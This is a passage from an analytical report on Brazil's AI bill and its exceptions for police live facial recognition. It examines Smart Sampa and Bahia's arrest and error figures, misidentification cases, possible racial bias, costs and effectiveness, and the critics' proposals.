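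The two bills could fit together, because the AI bill lists the purposes for which police may use live identification, while PL 1828, as the Chamber described it, mostly lists places. But if Congress passed PL 1828 without a list of purposes, a police force could argue that this more specific law permits live identification in any street for any public security purpose, and that the AI bill's four exceptions no longer apply. A sentence in PL 1828 making its permissions subject to the AI law would prevent this, provided Congress also passes the AI law.

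## Would the exceptions let surveillance spread?

Civil-society critics argue that Gomes's exceptions would legalize most of the ways Brazilian police already use facial recognition and make it easier to expand that use. They say a camera system has to scan everyone to find one person. They also argue that the systems' mistakes harm Black people most, and that the bill sets no risk level or governance rules for the excepted uses.

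### Scanning everyone to find one person

Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) and five other groups and campaigns wrote to Gomes on 9 May 2024, two weeks after he published his first draft. They argued that live systems "scan" everyone in the monitored space and so discourage people from exercising their rights, whether or not they are on a watchlist. They wrote that none of his exceptions would prevent this.

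The exceptions limit whom the police may look for, but critics are right that a live system still has to scan every passing face, even with a judge's order.

How much this harms other passers-by depends partly on what data the system keeps. Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Relatório de Transparência*, the city's first official report on its Smart Sampa camera program, states that the program stores no personal data except images of wanted and missing people, each linked to an ID number. If so, the system doesn't keep most people's templates. But the approved text has no express rule on deletion, so another city could keep them and dispute whether the LGPD's principles require deleting them.

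The video is also a risk. *Nunes defende Smart Sampa após vazamento e culpa agente da GCM* (Wentz, 2026) reports that Smart Sampa images leaked in October 2026 and that the city blamed improper access by a single municipal guard. Even if the city's account is complete, it means one person was able to cause the leak.

The letter also warned that the exception for crimes in progress could greatly increase the number of Brazilians in biometric databases. This is less convincing, because police chasing a robber from camera to camera need only the robber's face on the watchlist. The databases would grow, though, if police kept the face of everyone they chased, and the exception doesn't forbid that.

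### Do the exceptions cover what police already do?

In its August 2025 briefing for deputies, Coalizão Direitos na Rede argued that the exceptions defeat the purpose of the ban by regularizing much of the current use of facial recognition. Transparência Brasil and its allies said in a December 2025 statement that the exceptions cover all current use.

The results from São Paulo and Bahia mostly support the critics. Smart Sampa's face alerts led to 1,198 arrests between 22 May and 22 November 2025, according to the Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Segundo Relatório de Transparência*. All were of people with active warrants, so exception (d) would cover them. Robbery accounted for 113, drug trafficking for 98, theft for 90 and homicide for 38. About half fell under "other", which includes traffic offences and unpaid child support.

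Bahia, which has used facial recognition since 2019, also uses it mainly to find people with warrants. Its cameras located 870 people wanted over child support between January and September 2026, according to Bahia Notícias' *Reconhecimento facial localiza 870 devedores de pensão alimentícia na Bahia em 2026* (2026). By 15 October the system had led to about 2,000 arrests that year, according to state figures reported in Pimenta's *Reconhecimento facial ajuda a prender mais de 6,4 mil foragidos na Bahia* (2026). If the two counts are comparable, more than four in ten of the people found owed child support. Exception (d) would legalize this use as it stands, although it is much less urgent than catching dangerous fugitives, which is how supporters usually defend the cameras.

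"All" is still too strong, because the substitute sets conditions on searches for suspects and would make live identification illegal for any purpose outside its list, such as finding out who attends a protest. These limits would matter only if someone could check which faces the police had loaded.

### How far has the technology already spread?

The main national count comes from *Mapeando a Vigilância Biométrica* (CESeC/DPU, 2025), a study by CESeC, a security research centre at Candido Mendes University in Rio, and the Federal Public Defender's Office (DPU). The study surveyed the 26 states and the Federal District between July and December 2024, and 23 of the 27 replied. Rodrigues (2025), who covered it for the public news agency Agência Brasil, reports that it found at least 376 active projects as of April 2025, potentially watching nearly 83 million people, about 40% of the population.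 Slides on the study prepared for the Chamber of Deputies give lower figures, 337 projects and 81 million people, perhaps because they used an earlier count.

Projeto Panóptico's *Metodologia de monitoramento* explains how CESeC's monitoring project calculates both numbers. A project can be "active" while the government is still buying the equipment. The number of people "potentially watched" is the whole population of every municipality with facial recognition cameras in public places, in use or on trial. It therefore includes all of São Paulo's more than 11 million residents, even those who never pass a camera. The 83 million figure measures how many people live where police could scan their faces, whether or not police have done so.

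The growth in facial recognition projects is easier to establish. Panóptico's regional counts for 2024, reported in Pereira's *Dispersão da tecnologia de reconhecimento facial no âmbito da segurança pública brasileira* (2025), add up to 306 active projects. In September 2025, CESeC's coordinator, Pablo Nunes, gave deputies a total of 442 in his presentation *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*, but didn't say whether all were active.

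Individual systems are growing as well. Smart Sampa went from 21,310 cameras in November 2024 to 40,000 in September 2025, half of them owned by businesses, apartment buildings and homes that had connected them to the city's network. By October 2026 it had 50,000, according to Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Smart Sampa já mandou 3.629 foragidos de volta à prisão* (2026). That June, the city launched a helicopter with a facial recognition camera that would connect to the same system, according to Farias's *Prefeitura de SP lança helicóptero com câmera para reconhecimento facial* (2026). Nogueira's *O cerco silencioso contra a criminalidade em SP* (2026) describes the state's own network, which combines data from highways, the metro and private surveillance.

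All of this happened without the AI bill, so the exceptions can't have caused it. Whether they would let surveillance spread depends on the alternative. The approved text would restrict police slightly more than having no law, but unlike Pacheco's bill or a total ban, it would let hundreds of projects continue. It might also encourage some new ones, since a mayor whose lawyers doubted that the cameras were legal could point to the exceptions. But the growth so far suggests that few mayors have held back because of such doubts.

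The exceptions also limit what facial recognition may be used for, but not how many cameras may be installed or where. A city could put a camera on every corner and still claim to be looking only for people with outstanding warrants. The requirement that each use be "strictly necessary" might prevent this, but only if a court applied it to the whole network.

### How often do the systems flag the wrong person?

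CESeC documented 24 failures of facial recognition between 2019 and April 2025. The best known involved João Antônio Trindade Bastos, a 23-year-old personal trainer. In April 2024 military police took him out of the stands during a football final in Aracaju, searched him roughly and questioned him before telling him the system had misidentified him as a fugitive. His account spread online, and the state of Sergipe suspended police use of the technology.

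A year later, Smart Sampa misidentified an 80-year-old man at a health clinic as a wanted rapist, and police held him at a station for ten hours, according to Transparência Brasil and its allies. In Rio, officers stopped a man named Natan at Bonsucesso station. He said he was not the person in their photograph, and they eventually accepted this. When he asked why they had come straight to him, they pointed to a camera across the station, Brasil de Fato reported.

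São Paulo's own figures suggest that 24 is far too low as a national total.

| Smart Sampa face alerts | 21 Nov 2024 – 21 May 2025 | 22 May – 22 Nov 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People stopped | 1,246 | 1,334 |
| Arrested on an active warrant | 1,153 | 1,198 |
| Released on the spot | 11 | 7 |
| Taken to a station and released: warrant no longer valid | 53 | 88 |
| Taken to a station and released: error in the records | 6 | 5 |
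| Taken to a station and released: face mismatch | 23 | 36 |

One city recorded 23 face mismatches in six months, almost as many as CESeC found in the whole country in six years. Most people who are misidentified presumably never speak to a journalist.

The city instead emphasizes the statement in both reports that nobody was arrested because of a facial recognition error. This is true only if "arrested" means formally jailed. The 80-year-old man was held for ten hours during the first report's period, but under the city's definition he would count as taken in and released rather than arrested.

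Still, São Paulo's figures look much better than critics suggest. Rodrigues quotes the CESeC/DPU study as finding that more than half of police stops prompted by facial recognition in Brazil involved a wrong identification, but gives no place, period or number of stops. In São Paulo, face mismatches at the station made up 2.7% of stops in the second period, or 3.2% if everyone released on the spot is added. The "more than half" figure can't describe Smart Sampa unless the city's records are badly wrong.

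The software had correctly recognized most of the people whom police took to a station and then released. Their warrants had lapsed, but the courts hadn't updated the national database, so a better algorithm wouldn't have helped them. There were 141 such people over the year, and half had been wanted for child support.

#### Why both sides can be right about errors

Part of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Suppose a city scans a million faces in a day, and 200 of them belong to people on the watchlist. The software recognizes 90% of those 200 and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others.

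| Stage | Right person | Wrong person | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts from the software | 180 | about 1,000 | about 85% |
| Stops, if operators reject 99% of false alerts and 5% of true ones | 171 | about 10 | about 6% |

It can be true both that most alerts are wrong and that most stops are right, almost entirely because of the human check. At Smart Sampa, an operator compares the two faces, watches the video and confirms that the warrant is active before sending a patrol. The city's figures count stops, so they don't show how many false alerts the operators catch or how close they come to missing more.

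Police in Rio de Janeiro have stated a false-positive rate of 9–10%. This is probably a share of alerts or of stops. It can't be a share of all passers-by, because a million scans would then produce about 100,000 false alerts. A 10% rate would be impressively low for alerts, but for stops it would mean that officers confronted the wrong person one time in ten.

São Paulo raised its similarity threshold from 90% to 92% after reviewing its early results, and the second report credits the change with reducing false positives. Yet the number of people taken to a station because of a face mismatch rose from 23 to 36. The camera network nearly doubled over roughly the same period, so the error rate per scan may well have fallen even as errors affected more people. The scale of surveillance is therefore a concern even if the software keeps improving.

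### Do the errors fall hardest on Black people?

The May 2024 letter to Gomes referred to studies that had found a higher chance of error for Black people, especially Black women. The CESeC/DPU study cites international research in which some systems' error rates were 10 to 100 times higher for Black, Indigenous and Asian people than for white people. Nunes told deputies that studies from 2025 still found such biases despite technical progress. These findings are good grounds for suspicion, but the gap varies between products, so a result for one algorithm doesn't show how the one in São Paulo performs.

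The Brazilian evidence mostly concerns arrests. CESeC identified 184 arrests made through facial recognition in 2019, and more than 90% were of Black people, according to Rápido no Ar's *Reconhecimento facial está presente em todos os estados do Brasil*. Nunes acknowledged in the same story that his team could not track many other arrests, so the sample may not be typical.

In Smart Sampa's second report, 354 of the 606 arrested people whose colour was recorded, or 58%, were Black or brown (*preta* or *parda*). The 2022 census put the share in the city at roughly 43%. But the warrants didn't list a colour for the other 592 people arrested, so the share among everyone arrested could even be below the city's.

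Even complete arrest data wouldn't show whether the software's errors are biased, because correct arrests reflect whom the courts want and where the city puts its cameras. To test for bias, researchers would need to compare the people wrongly stopped with the people scanned. Warrant records can't help much, since they describe the wanted person and not the passer-by the software mistook for them. In *Smart Sampa samba em seus erros*, a critical opinion column, Miguel (2026) calls the system a "black box" on this question.

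Unequal errors can also arise without a biased algorithm. Suppose a watchlist has 600 Black people and 400 white people, and the software confuses people only with others of their own group, at the same rate per comparison for both groups. A Black passer-by has 600 possible false matches and a white passer-by has 400, so the Black passer-by is about 50% more likely to trigger a false alert. If policing has already put more Black people on the list, Black people with no connection to any crime would face more false alerts as a result.

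The premise is therefore plausible, but nobody has shown that it holds for the main Brazilian systems. The bill's guarantee against discrimination would be much easier to enforce if cities had to publish the systems' errors by race.

### What do the cameras achieve, and at what cost?

Supporters can point to results. By October 2026, São Paulo credited Smart Sampa with capturing 3,629 fugitives and helping police make 6,850 arrests in *flagrante*, though ordinary cameras may have helped with some of those arrests without a face match. Bahia had made more than 6,400 arrests using facial recognition since 2019. By early November 2026, the state's arrests for the year had exceeded its 2025 total of 2,060, according to Jornal da Mídia's *Reconhecimento facial da Bahia supera em novembro total de prisões de 2025* (2026).

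The city had also found 300 missing people with the system by November, according to Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Smart Sampa ajuda GCM a localizar 300 pessoas desaparecidas na capital* (2026). One was a woman who was reunited with her family after cameras identified her in the east of the city, ten days after she disappeared, according to Veja São Paulo's *Mulher desaparecida há dez dias é reencontrada pela família em SP* (2026). A total ban on police use would stop police from finding missing people this way, and the critics who want a ban rarely discuss such cases.

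It is less clear that the cameras reduce crime. Nunes presented a study of Smart Sampa that found no significant effect on the city's crime figures. The study used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a place with a new policy to the change over the same period in places without it. In Salvador, Bahia's capital, street robberies and violent attacks didn't change significantly between 2019 and 2022, according to a Panóptico researcher quoted in Expresso Carioca's *Uso do reconhecimento facial preocupa entidades*. This is weaker evidence because the pandemic disrupted crime in those years. Neither result rules out a small effect, and catching a murderer is worthwhile even if the robbery rate stays the same.

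Transparência Brasil and its allies estimate that Smart Sampa costs about R$10 million a month. Over the six months of the second report, that comes to roughly R$50,000 per arrest, though the money also pays for other uses of the cameras. They estimate that Bahia has spent R$600 million since 2019, or about R$94,000 for each of its 6,400 arrests. But the CESeC/DPU study found only R$160 million of public investment across the 23 states and districts that replied, including Bahia. The two figures can't measure the same thing, and the critics should explain the difference before using either in a budget debate.

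These results matter for law as well as policy, because a court deciding whether scanning a station was proportionate would need to know what the scanning achieved. It couldn't tell from the number of arrests alone, because police would have found some of those people without the scanning.

### The "normative limbo" and what critics want instead

The coalition is right about the missing risk level when it complains of a "normative limbo". But the December 2025 statement goes too far in claiming that no governance structure in the text covers the excepted uses, because the general conditions in paragraph 2 of article 13 apply to all four. That paragraph does lack a routine way to check whether police comply, such as an audit, a public report or a clear duty to assess the impact beforehand.

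São Paulo shows that such duties are feasible. The city already publishes its stops and releases, with a data protection impact report attached, without the AI bill requiring it. Most of what outsiders know about Smart Sampa's errors comes from those reports. A smaller town might struggle to produce them, but if it can't count its wrongful stops, it probably shouldn't use live facial recognition.

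Critics have disagreed about how strongly to oppose the exceptions. Data Privacy Brasil, a research and advocacy organization, backed the November 2024 text as a whole, while Coalizão Direitos na Rede asked deputies to delete every exception for public security. Supporting the whole text makes sense for a group that cares about the bill's other protections, especially when the Chamber's rapporteur already finds the police clause too restrictive. But it also means accepting exceptions that will be hard to narrow once police forces can cite them as law.

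Nunes told deputies that he would prefer a general ban, but that if the exceptions stay, they should depend on a specific law and carry the duties of high-risk systems, including independent audits and published performance figures. His slides quote a version of the clause that differs from the approved text, so his objection to the undefined term "serious crime" does not apply to the approved text. His main demands are still relevant to it, and requiring a specific law would restore the condition that Gomes removed in April 2024.
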